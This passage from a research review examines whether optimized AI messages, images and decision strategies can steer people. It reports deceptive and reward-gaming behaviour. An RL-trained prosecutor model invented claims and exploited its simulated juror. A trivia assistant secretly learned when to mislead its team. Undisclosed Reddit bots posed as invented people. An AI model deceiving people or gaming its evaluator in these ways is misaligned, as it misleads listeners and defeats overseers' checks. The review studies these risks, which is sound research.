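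Some of the inventions may be mistakes rather than lies. Wei and colleagues later showed the prosecutor model its own invented claims and asked whether they were true. As training went on, the model became worse at recognizing that the claims in a given set were invented. It also made more errors when asked in the middle of the argument than when asked separately.

Telling the model which tactics to avoid helped at first, but the effect wore off as training continued. Additional training taught the model to spot invented claims almost perfectly but didn't make it noticeably more honest. Lowering the reward each time the model used a misleading or coercive tactic worked better and cut the number of these tactics by more than half. But with this penalty, the juror's average increase in belief grew by only about a quarter during training, much less than without it.

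Even that improvement may be partly illusory, because the same language model played the juror, applied the penalties and counted the tactics. The prosecutor could have learned to mislead in ways this model fails to notice. No real people served as jurors, and the simulated juror heard no defense lawyer who might have exposed a made-up claim. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is much steeper here than in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Their system chose among a few ordinary drafts, whereas 100 rounds of reinforcement learning changed what the prosecutor wrote.

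### How a persuader exploits a simulation

A surrogate listener is never an exact copy of a person. Suppose a persuader can send three replies, with these effects in points of belief:

| Reply | Effect on the simulated listener | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the objection | 6 | 6 |
| Answers it and adds an invented figure | 9 | 5 |
| Repeats "you should now raise your rating" | 14 | 0 |

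A persuader that considers only the first reply does equally well on both measures. One that searches more widely finds the third reply, which scores more than twice as high but has no effect on people. More training can therefore raise the score while making the persuader worse at persuading people.

Testing the reply again on the same simulated listener can reveal the winner's curse but not this error, because the new test will give the same misleading result. Only a test on people can show whether the reply works on them.

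The simulations contain several quirks of this kind. In Liu and colleagues' scenarios, the listener becomes permanently resistant to a tactic that the persuader has used more than twice without progress. The researchers chose that limit, and a persuader could learn to change tactics after two failed attempts. Cheng and colleagues found that language models convicted at different rates when the same evidence came in a different order, even when told to follow Bayes' rule, under which order should not matter. Training could teach a prosecutor to use whichever order makes the model more likely to convict. Order can affect human jurors too, but not necessarily in the same way.

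After training, Wei and colleagues' prosecutor used phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". This wording suits a juror who must report a number after every argument, but it would sound strange in a courtroom.

A model trained to persuade can learn to raise its score without winning the decision that the score is supposed to predict. When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight on the three belief questions, the best version of their model raised the listener's measured belief as much as before, but full acceptance fell from 52.5% to 30.0%.

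### Does the training work on people?

Tests on other AI models show that Liu and colleagues' persuader learned more than the quirks of the one model it had practiced on. On a set of 60 scenarios, that model fully accepted the persuader's proposals in 52% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%. But language models learn from similar text and may share weaknesses that people do not have, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the training would work on people.

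The reward model in Hackenburg and colleagues' study is the best evidence that a model of listeners can guide persuasion of real people. It was trained on real changes of opinion, and the replies it chose persuaded new participants. But it could only pick from 12 to 20 replies that an ordinary chatbot had written, which left little opportunity for its errors to be exploited. Its success doesn't show what would happen if researchers used it to train a chatbot with reinforcement learning for thousands of steps.

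Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, also tested trained models on 835 people in the United States. They used arguments and human ratings as training data, without a simulated listener. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it from refusing requests, and then on persuasive arguments. Finally, they gave it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to prefer the one that had raised agreement more. Each participant read texts on ten issues, such as whether to abolish the penny. The model personalized these texts using the participant's profile, except in the control group, which read neutral texts.

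| Text | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same model after training on arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model after training on preferences | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training on arguments made Dalmiere's model significantly more persuasive, and training on preferences had no detectable further effect. Hackenburg and colleagues seemed to find the reverse, with imitation failing and a reward model helping, but their models could already argue competently before the extra training. Dalmiere's model had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, so practice on ordinary arguments may have restored a basic skill.

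The model may also have had little left to learn from the preference training, because the examples came from the same collection of arguments. The standard deviations imply an interval from about −0.05 to 0.06 for the effect of the preference training, so it could have added up to three-quarters as much as the training on arguments did. The researchers did not preregister the study. GPT-4 has persuaded people in several other experiments, but its texts did no better than neutral ones here, which suggests that the texts or the measurements were unusual in some way.

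## Can images and decision tasks be optimized to steer people, and does this carry over to text?

When Hackenburg and colleagues optimized a chatbot's replies for real people, the system could only choose among 12 to 20 drafts. Researchers can search much more thoroughly with images, by calculating how to alter every part of a picture so that a computer model mislabels it. They then show the altered picture to people. Other researchers have trained a neural network to steer people's choices in simple games, one move at a time. The image and game experiments don't use arguments, but they test on people the results of a thorough search against a model of a person.

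### How to make an adversarial image

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. A color image 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them, which give the brightness of red, green and blue in each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. An image classifier is a model that turns this list into a probability for each category, such as 95% for "cat" and 1% for "dog". An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong. To make a cat count as a dog, a researcher looks for the change that maximizes:

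probability of "dog" for (photograph + change)

while no number moves by more than a fixed limit.

The researcher has the classifier's complete formula, so they can use calculus to work out whether raising or lowering each number would make "dog" more likely. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) moved every number two levels in the direction that made "dog" more likely, moved any that had passed the limit back to it, and repeated the calculation.

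Small changes can have a large effect when many of them add up. Suppose moving any one number by one level changes a simple classifier's score for "dog" by 0.0001. Moving all 150,528 numbers one level in the helpful direction raises the score by about 15. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.04. Random noise is therefore a poor guide to what an optimized change of the same size can do.

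Researchers can't run this calculation on a person because nobody has a formula for the human brain. They rely instead on *transfer*, which means that an image that fools one classifier often fools others, even ones with a different design or different training data. This is probably because classifiers come to depend on some of the same patterns in photographs. An image that fools several classifiers is more likely to fool another. If people also depend on some of those patterns, a classifier can stand in for them, much as a simulated listener does when researchers train a persuader.

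### Fooling people who get only a glimpse

Elsayed and colleagues optimized images to fool ten classifiers at once and kept only those that fooled all ten. They also added a layer that blurs an image more toward its edges, as the eye does, so that the search would not depend on details people can't see. They showed the images to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that limit how long the brain can process an image. The participants chose between two categories, such as cat and dog, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Pixel values changed by up to 32 of the 255 levels, which is visible, but Elsayed and colleagues judged the changes too small to alter what an unhurried viewer would call the picture.

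People made more mistakes with these images than with images that had the same change added upside down. Both versions are equally distorted, but the intended version fooled two classifiers not used in the search 57 to 89% of the time, compared with less than 2% for the upside-down version. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) seems to describe the same experiment, with identical group sizes, and reports that people's mistakes increased by 4 to 9 percentage points.

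A change could also cause mistakes by hiding the features that distinguish a cat from a dog. To rule this out, Elsayed and colleagues took a picture of neither a cat nor a dog, such as an airplane, and altered it toward "dog" by up to 40 levels. People then had to call it a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of categories tested, people picked the intended answer significantly more than half the time. The bias was clear in their quick answers but not statistically significant in their slow ones.

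### Slight biases in forced choices

People with plenty of time can often guess how a machine has misclassified an image. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments, most of which asked people to guess what a machine had called an image. The first used 48 patterns that other researchers had generated from scratch to fool a classifier, rather than by making limited changes to a photograph. Participants looked for as long as they liked, then chose between the machine's label, such as "bagel", and a label from another image. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

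A round golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, but a person can see this without thinking it is a bagel. Zhou and Firestone make the same distinction and compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that even this agreement with machines was weak and varied widely between people and images. They think participants made educated guesses from features such as color. When they controlled which images and answers people saw, along with other details of the design, agreement dropped to near chance. The two sides disagree about how similar human and machine vision are, but neither has evidence that participants mistook the patterns for real objects.

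Veerabadran and colleagues also gave people unlimited time, but used much smaller changes of 2 to 16 levels. In one experiment, 389 participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. For example, the photograph might show an omelet, with one version altered toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". The researchers sometimes asked which version looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. Because the pair stayed the same while the question changed, someone who always picked the more distorted picture would score 50%, the same as by guessing.

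With changes of only two levels, people picked the intended picture 52% of the time. A classifier that had played no part in making the images did so 85.3% of the time. A score of 52% is what would result if the change decided 4% of the answers and people guessed the rest:

0.04 × 100% + 0.96 × 50% = 52%

The bias is too consistent to be chance, and it grew with the size of the change. But neither picture in such a pair looks much like a cat, so even a very faint resemblance can decide which one people choose. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single images and asked what was in them, people made few mistakes even with changes of 16 levels, and the altered omelet still looked like an omelet.

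### Changing what people report seeing

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced much larger effects by optimizing images against robust classifiers, which are trained on adversarial examples with the correct labels. This training makes them harder to fool with changes that look meaningless to people, so the changes that do fool them tend to be ones people notice too.

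They limited the length of the change to each picture, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each number in the picture on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit was 30 in the main results, while two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose among nine kinds of animal, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

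When the goal was only to hide the original animal, about 90% of answers no longer named it. When the goal was to make people see a particular other animal, they named that animal 60% of the time. Images made using a standard classifier had almost no effect, and people can still recognize objects covered by random noise of the same magnitude. People missed the original animal about as often at any viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds. When the method was applied to arbitrary photographs from the internet, people named the intended animal 55% of the time.

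This is a change in what people say they see, unlike a 52% preference between two omelets. It is harder to decide whether the change to the image is small. If the search spread a length of 30 evenly, each number would move by about 20 of the 255 levels, which is between the largest change Veerabadran and colleagues used and the 32 levels in the earlier study. But the search may also concentrate the change, for instance by turning 300 pixels from black to white and leaving the other 49,876 alone. It can therefore draw features of a dog where people will notice them, and a person who then answers "dog" may be describing the altered picture correctly. Gaziv and colleagues showed the images for at most 800 milliseconds, so their results do not show what people would say after a careful look.

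### How closely do classifiers match people?

Images optimized against a classifier can influence people even if the classifier does not categorize images as people do. To expose such differences, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for images that pairs of robust classifiers would label differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. They used an image generator trained on photographs to keep the results from turning into noise. For each of 1,008 images, ten people chose between the two labels with no time limit.

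Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6 to 51.3% of the images optimized against it, while the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85 to 87% of the time. The two classifiers in a pair always gave opposite answers, so the average over all four had to be 50%, however well any one of them matched human vision. But no classifier did clearly better than its rivals. If one of them had matched human vision, it would have agreed with people more than 85% of the time.

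Seventeen other robust classifiers that had no role in making the images provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that resisted attacks better did not agree with participants more often. Because these images came from a search for disagreement, the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary photographs.

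The findings of Reznik and colleagues are compatible with those of Gaziv's team. A search guided by a classifier that shares some of people's sensitivities can find images that steer people, even though the classifier can also give high scores to images that don't.

A surrogate can also imitate one person. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, collected 116,715 judgments of ambiguous handwritten digits from 246 people, or about 475 from each. They fitted a separate network to each person, which improved predictions of that person's answers by about 5 percentage points over a network fitted to everyone. They then used two people's networks to generate digits that one person should read as, for example, a 3 and the other as a 7. These digits made the two people disagree significantly more often than a random baseline did. This study comes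 closer than the other image studies to optimizing against an individual, although it uses images that people already disagree about.

### Steering a person's choices step by step

An image is a fixed message once the search is over, because it does not respond to the viewer. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a system that does respond, in three stages:

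1. They recorded people performing a simple task and trained a network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards.
2. They trained a second network, the *adversary*, to steer the first. It practiced on simulated players and learned from trial and error which moves led to the choices it was supposed to produce.
3. They let the adversary loose on new people. In two of the three tasks, the first network followed each person's actual choices, and the adversary used this record to pick its next move.

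| Task | What the adversary controlled | Did it follow the person's choices? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 choices between two squares | When each square would pay a reward | Yes | People chose the target square 70% of the time, against 50% for an even split |
| 350 signals to press a key or hold back | The order of the signals | No | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Ten rounds of investing | How much of each investment to repay | Yes | Higher earnings for the adversary, or more equal ones, depending on its goal |

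In the first task, the adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square. It learned to put rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. If it placed every reward when the person had an 80% chance of choosing the target, the person would find about 20 of the target's 25 rewards and only about 5 of the other square's. The target would seem four times as rewarding, so the person could reasonably prefer it based on this misleading sample.

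All 157 people in this test faced the adversary. Dezfouli and colleagues compared their choices with the even split that equal rewards might suggest, not with a control group rewarded at random, so the 20-point difference is not strictly a treatment effect.

The adversary's success depends on how well the first network imitates people. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* simulated the same kind of task with an artificial player that follows a known learning rule. The player chose the target 64% of the time under a reward schedule optimized for the right rule, 55% under one based on common sense, and 53% under one optimized for a wrong rule. Dezfouli's adversary for human players achieved 55.2% against an artificial player, while one trained for that player achieved about 73%. A persuader who optimizes against the wrong model of the listener may do no better than one who follows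 common sense.

The key-pressing task gives the weakest evidence about adaptation, because the adversary received no information about the person's responses. The adversary put more of the rare "hold back" signals toward the end, where people in the earlier data had made more mistakes. This added about two errors in 350 trials.

In the investment task, a person could send any part of 20 units to the adversary in each round. The researchers tripled that amount, and the adversary chose how much to return. When its goal was to earn as much as possible, it made generous repayments at first to build trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Some of its gain came from keeping more of the money, so its earnings overstate how much it changed people's behavior. Another version, whose goal was equal earnings, repaid more and led people to invest more over the rounds.

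These experiments are the closest laboratory case of optimizing against a person step by step. The chatbot that Hackenburg and colleagues tested chose the best-scoring reply at each turn, but it wasn't trained to plan a whole conversation. Dezfouli's adversary learned to maximize its total reward over the session, so it could accept less reward early to get more later. In that respect, it resembles a search for the best dialogue strategy.

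The tasks were much narrower than a conversation. In each round, the adversary had four possible moves in the squares task and five in the investment game, and the participant had a few replies. Participants earned one cent for each reward, so a bad choice cost them almost nothing. The adversary also controlled the rewards, whereas someone who argues for a policy controls only what the listener hears about it.

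Later studies have extended this work without making it much more like persuasion. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes a competition in which each of 3,521 people played the two-option game against one of several algorithms. One algorithm rewarded the target side in a regular pattern and interrupted the pattern whenever the person chose the other side. This method relies on the simple idea that patterns attract people.

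People also vary around the average. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analyzed two-option and key-pressing tasks with smaller, more interpretable networks and classed 36% of people as resistant to steering. A measure of each person's earlier responses to rewards predicted their susceptibility fairly well (correlation −0.60).

Belief plays a larger part in *Learning to Lie*, where teams of three answered trivia questions with an AI assistant that was secretly working against them. The assistant learned a model of how the team's trust in it changed, and used this to decide how to mislead them. It harmed the team's results with each of the two trust models tested. An assistant that gave wrong answers at random would also do some harm, so the effect of adapting is only the extra harm from choosing the right moments.

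### Does the argument carry over to text?

Images optimized against a classifier can affect people in ways that random changes of the same size do not. This suggests that text optimized against a language model might change beliefs much more than ordinary messages do, if the model resembles a reader as a classifier resembles a viewer. The comparison assumes that the model is a good substitute for the person, that a small change can be measured, that the response is immediate, and that a computer can search the possible inputs.

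Even for vision, the surrogates only partly match people, and beliefs are probably harder to model. Most people recognize a dog similarly, but their response to an argument depends on what they already know and whom they trust. Wei and Zhang's team needed about 475 answers from each person to gain 5 percentage points in predicting how that person read digits. A persuader can't collect 475 reactions to arguments about immigration from one person, because the early arguments may change how that person reacts to the later ones. A rough surrogate can still help choose among ordinary replies, as Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model did, but a wider search would be more likely to select messages that the surrogate wrongly rates as persuasive.

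The idea of a small change is even harder to transfer to text. If each number in an image can change by at most two levels, a photograph of an omelet will still show an omelet. In text, deleting the word "not" reverses a claim, while rewriting every sentence may leave it intact. Researchers could require the facts and conclusions to stay the same and optimize only the wording, but someone would have to judge whether they had. Without such a limit, a large effect is not a sign of a hidden weakness, because people should change their minds when they read strong new evidence, just as they should report a dog when one has been drawn into a picture.

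Text may also be less able than images to cause an instant mistake, but more able to cause a lasting one. The images in the 2018 study influenced people who had only a fraction of a second to look, mainly when they answered quickly, and Veerabadran and colleagues found only slight biases when people could look for as long as they liked. A reader can reread a paragraph, remember a fact that contradicts it, or look up a source, although few people in an online survey are likely to verify a chatbot's figures. Memory can also help the persuader, since the effect of the conspiracy conversations lasted for two months.

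The difficulty of searching through text is a weaker objection. The numbers in an image can change gradually, so one calculation shows how to improve all of them, and Gaziv and colleagues could make 100 images in less than five minutes. Words can't be adjusted this way, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 words. But a search can work without calculus and without trying every option. Optimization found effective ways to place the rewards in the two-square task from about 6 × 10^46 possibilities. Reznik and colleagues made their images by testing a few candidates at a time and searching near the best. Language models already restrict the search to readable text. The greater problem is scoring each candidate accurately, which again requires a good surrogate.

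In the image experiments, people's tolerance of random noise did not show that they would tolerate an optimized change of the same size. Similarly, small effects from ordinary messages cannot show that every possible message has a small effect. A highly persuasive text is therefore conceivable, but the image experiments do not show that one exists.

If readers resisted an optimized text, the result would also be hard to interpret, because the two explanations that Elsayed and colleagues offer for images could apply to text. Unhurried viewers usually resisted their images, perhaps because the extra processing protects people, or perhaps because people have other weaknesses that the classifiers used to make the images could not reveal.

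Elsayed's and Veerabadran's teams both raise the possibility that someone could subtly alter a politician's photograph to make the person look more trustworthy, but neither tested it. Such an experiment would show whether an optimized image can change an opinion about a person, but not whether optimized text can overcome a reader's objections.

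## Could an experiment measure how far an optimized message can move a person?

Researchers cannot preregister the text of an optimized message, because it does not exist yet when they plan the experiment, but they can preregister the procedure that will produce it. The plan should name the exact model version, the instructions, what information about the listener the model may receive, and whether it may invent facts. It should also specify the outcome measure, a stopping rule, and limits on how many drafts the system may write and how many people may react to them. Without a stopping rule, researchers could keep searching until one test happened to go well and then report that test.

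Wardle and colleagues contrast chatbots with an online game about fake news that gives a limited set of responses from a fixed decision tree. Researchers could register every branch of such a game, but for a chatbot they can register only what determines its responses.

After the search, the researchers freeze its output, which may be a finished text or a chatbot with its reward model, and test it on new people against a control group. Using new people prevents the winner's curse from inflating the estimate.

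The estimate is still for only one message that the search produced. If that message moves people 12 points, a second run might find one that moves them only 6. To measure the procedure, researchers have to run the whole search several times and test every winner. If the winners' true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, a single winner's effect will typically be about 3 points from the procedure's average, and the average of nine winners will be about 1 point from it. Even with nine runs, researchers don't learn how well the discarded drafts would have worked, and one of those may have been stronger than any winner.

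### What an average leaves open

Random assignment shows how far a message moves people on average, not how far it moved any particular person. An average effect of 5 points could arise in very different ways:

| Who moves | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Everyone moves 5 points | 5 |
| One person in ten moves 50 points and the rest do not move | 5 |
| Half move 20 points toward the message and half move 10 points away | 5 |

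The spread of people's answers gives some evidence of how far individuals moved. If one person in ten moves 50 points, answers will usually vary more in the treated group than in the control group. But different individual changes can produce the same data. Suppose half the control group ends at 40 and half at 60, while half the treated group ends at 45 and half at 65. Everyone may have moved up 5 points, or people who would have been at 40 may have jumped to 65 while people who would have been at 60 fell to 45.

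Asking people for their opinion before and during the conversation narrows the possibilities. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people and asked for their opinion after each of its messages. They sorted 84 people into a cluster of 44 who moved about 4 points on average and a cluster of 40 who moved about 44 points. The overall average of 23 points describes neither cluster well. However, the sorting method, k-means, divides people into groups even when they differ only by degree, so these may not be two distinct types of person. The figures also measure change over time, and some people's answers would have changed without GPT-5's messages.

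For a yes-or-no outcome, a control group does put limits on how many people a message moved. In the first conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues, 27.4% of the treated group ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The difference of 25 percentage points is the share of people the conversation moved below the midpoint, minus the share who would have ended below it without the conversation but did not. Sampling error aside, the conversation therefore moved between 25% and 27.4% of people below the midpoint.

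Finding a listener's worst case is harder. Even if researchers knew exactly how one message had affected each person, another allowed message might have had a larger effect. Testing more messages can raise the lower bound on the largest possible effect, but researchers cannot establish the maximum unless they can test every allowed message.

### How much would a thousand failures rule out?

Researchers could instead define success as some large change, such as making a person confident in a claim they had firmly rejected, and count how often a procedure achieves it. Suppose they make 1,000 independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, the probability of this result would be:

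(1 − p)^1000

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so we can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is no higher than about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the upper limit after n failures and no successes is roughly 3/n. The same rule gives the 6% limit for the 49 advertisements from 2016.

A limit of 0.3% sounds reassuring, but a persuader may be able to try many times. If p really were 0.3%, the chance of at least one success would grow like this:

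| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 500 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

The true chance may be much lower, or zero. But 1,000 failures cannot rule out a 78% chance of at least one success in 500 attempts. To lower that figure to 5%, researchers would need about 29,000 attempts without a success. The limit would apply only to the procedure they tested, so a stronger model or a longer search would need a new test.

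### People remember earlier attempts

The calculation assumes that one attempt does not affect the next. With a language model, researchers can ensure this by starting each attempt in a new conversation, so the model is in the same state each time. A person cannot be reset this way, so someone who hears a fortieth argument for the same claim remembers rejecting the previous 39, and may be tired or suspicious. Later attempts could also work better than earlier ones, if the claim becomes familiar or the persuader learns what the person cares about.

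Making one attempt on each of 1,000 people avoids these problems, but it measures the average chance that a single attempt succeeds, not the chance that repeated attempts on one person would. Suppose that average is 0.3%. If everyone has that chance at every attempt, 500 attempts on one person would succeed at least once 78% of the time. If instead 0.3% of people give in to every attempt and everyone else to none, 500 attempts on a randomly chosen person would succeed only 0.3% of the time. The experiment with 1,000 people cannot distinguish between these cases.

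Researchers could try to persuade the same person about several unrelated claims. This would show whether some people are generally easier to persuade, but not what persistence achieves on a single claim. Researchers could also practice on a simulated listener, which they can reset, but the results would then depend on the simulation. Moore and colleagues found that an ordinary language model playing the listener moved 7.6 points toward what they call a naive persuader, while a listener they had built around explicit, connected beliefs moved 6.9 points away.

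Suspicion may protect people less than one would expect. In the experiment reported in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI argued for an assigned ranking of stocks and sometimes used the participant's personal information in its argument. Participants noticed the personalization without being told about it, and it still influenced them. But noticing that a message is personalized is different from believing that its author is hostile, and someone who has caught a persuader lying may react quite differently.

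### Two views of human vulnerability

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to mislead because they compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it and consider whether the speaker is trustworthy. He concludes that propaganda and advertising mostly fail, except when they tell people what they already want to hear. The near-zero effects that Kalla and Broockman found in general elections fit this view. The large effects of the conspiracy conversations are also consistent with it, because Mercier expects good arguments to change minds.

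Some AI safety researchers worry about what a much stronger search for persuasive messages might find. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, discuss *debate*, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner. The method rewards honesty only if honest arguments tend to win, so it depends on how well people judge. Irving and Askell treat this as an open question and propose experiments in which people play the AI debaters.

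In his writing on "security amplification", the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the danger from inputs that make a system misbehave depends less on how common they are than on how hard they are to find. When the system is a human judge, a determined search could find a message that makes the judge decide badly even if nearly every message is harmless.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because the campaign studies measured the average effects of messages that people had written, and Christiano is concerned about rare messages that nobody would write without a search. People could be good at resisting ordinary messages and still be vulnerable to unusual ones. Mercier can answer that people's defenses are general, so someone who distrusts an unsupported claim from a stranger should also distrust it after a machine has improved the wording.

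The vigilance view would be hard to defend if a search found messages that reliably convinced new people of false claims, even though those people had grounds for doubt, time to check and money at stake. It would be even harder to defend if the effect kept growing as the search got longer. The experiments in which GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories are only a partial test, because the participants started out undecided, earned nothing for being right, and had little reason to think that the chatbot would invent evidence.

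Evidence against the other view is harder to get, because its defenders can always say that a stronger search would have succeeded. A failed search would count for more if it had used varied drafts and a surrogate listener that predicted real people well, and if extra searching had stopped improving the results. Defenders could also commit in advance to how much searching they expect a large effect to require.

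Writers also disagree about how much laboratory results matter outside the laboratory. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that AI systems can persuade people but that turning this into real-world influence may be harder. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, places current AI between an average person and an average professional persuader, mainly because its visible influence is smaller than experiments suggest. Linch also thinks that experiments don't bring out everything the models can do, partly because ethics limits what researchers may try. Limited influence so far is weak evidence about the worst case, since few persuaders have had both the means to run a strong search for persuasive messages and a large audience that keeps listening.

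### Measurements that researchers could make

Researchers can measure how the effect changes as the search gets longer, even if they can't measure the worst case. They would randomly assign people to messages that a reward model picked from 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 drafts. If the drafts' true effects follow a bell curve, the expected gain is r × T × c(n), the same formula as for a chatbot that selects its replies. The table shows the gains when r × T is 1 point, as when T is 2.5 and r is 0.4.

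| Drafts | Expected gain over a single draft |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 2.3 |
| 256 | 2.8 |

Gains well above this curve would suggest that a few drafts are exceptionally persuasive. If the gains began to shrink while the reward model's scores kept rising, the search would be exploiting errors in the reward model.

Generating more drafts costs little compared with recruiting participants. If opinions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment needs about 800 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference between a single draft and the best of 256. Comparing the best of 64 with the best of 256 takes about 27,000 per group. Researchers can therefore find out fairly easily whether searching through drafts helps at all, but they need a huge experiment to learn whether the gains have leveled off, and any estimate for a million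 drafts would be a guess.

Researchers could also give the persuader more opportunities by randomly assigning people to one, five or twenty sessions and asking everyone for their opinion on the same date. The eight-week study by Velez and colleagues shows that long exposure doesn't guarantee a large effect, although the subject never came up for many participants.

Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes a month-long trial with 3,500 people that varied how much contact they had with an AI and how strongly it sought a relationship with them. Participants came to want more of the AI's company even as they enjoyed it less. Moderately relationship-seeking models produced the strongest attachment, so testing only the two extremes would have missed the largest effect.

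Answering some important questions requires trying to make people believe something false. Researchers can limit the harm by choosing a trivial claim, such as that one obscure river is longer than another, and correcting it afterward. They should also check what participants believe some weeks later, since people may forget the correction and remember the claim. But people hold no firm opinion about trivial claims and lose nothing by being persuaded, so the results would probably exaggerate how easily the same people change their minds about something that matters to them.

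Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to resist and makes it costly to give an answer just to please the researchers. One method asks people how likely a claim is to be true and pays:

£1 × [1 − (truth − answer)²]

Here the truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who thinks the claim has a 70% chance of being true expects to earn 79 pence by answering 70%, but 75 pence by answering 90% to please the researchers. The difference is only 4 pence, so the payments may need to be larger. The method also works only for questions with a known answer, which rules out questions of value such as how many immigrants a country should admit.

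Incentives don't always protect people. Gausen describes games in which about 16,000 participants earned more if they kept a secret from an AI. The AI systems were better than humans at getting the secret out of them. Giving away a secret is different from accepting a false belief, but in both cases people acted against their own interests.

### The Reddit experiment

A team from the University of Zurich tested selected AI replies on people who had not agreed to take part. Users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that makes them reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team posted comments under 1,061 of these posts without revealing that language models had written them.

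The team had preregistered the study. According to its extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post. A language model compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the winner went online. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the system:

| Version | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
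|---|---|---|
| Saw only the post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Also saw the author's inferred age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Comments by ordinary users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Personal data made little difference, much as in the survey experiments. Training on successful comments seems to have made the replies worse, although the trained version also used a different mix of models.

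The advantage over ordinary users is large, but it isn't a treatment effect, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to AI or human replies. They also left out posts that were later deleted, which reduced the sample to 478. A delta shows that someone reconsidered part of their view, but not how far they moved. Since every version posted the tournament winner, nobody can tell how much the search improved on a single draft.

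404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots also used invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black critic of the Black Lives Matter movement. Users may have awarded some of the deltas because of an invented life story rather than an argument.

The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers say one of them checked every comment for harm before it went online. They planned to inform the forum only after the experiment ended. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning. Reddit's chief legal officer announced legal action. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*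 reports that the university then said the team would not publish its results, and that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

Linch calls the experiment unethical but more realistic than laboratory studies, because people who use AI to manipulate others will not ask for consent either. Asking for consent makes a study less realistic, because people who know they are in a persuasion experiment may be more careful or more obliging than usual. But researchers can keep some of the realism by recruiting people for a long study and telling them that some messages will be misleading, without saying which ones. Participants can then refuse or withdraw, which Reddit's users could not do.

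Even if participants consent, a search for the strongest effect will tend to find whatever works on the most vulnerable of them, so the plan needs to exclude topics such as medical treatment and include a rule for stopping when someone becomes distressed. Wardle and colleagues add that arguing with a chatbot may strengthen the beliefs of people who resist it, and that published transcripts can expose what participants revealed about themselves. Researchers who found an unusually powerful way to mislead people would also have to decide whether to publish it.

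### How developers and governments test manipulation

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation among the severe risks the company monitors, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. The company has also defined a warning level for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behavior in ways that "could lead to severe harm" (Google DeepMind, 2026).

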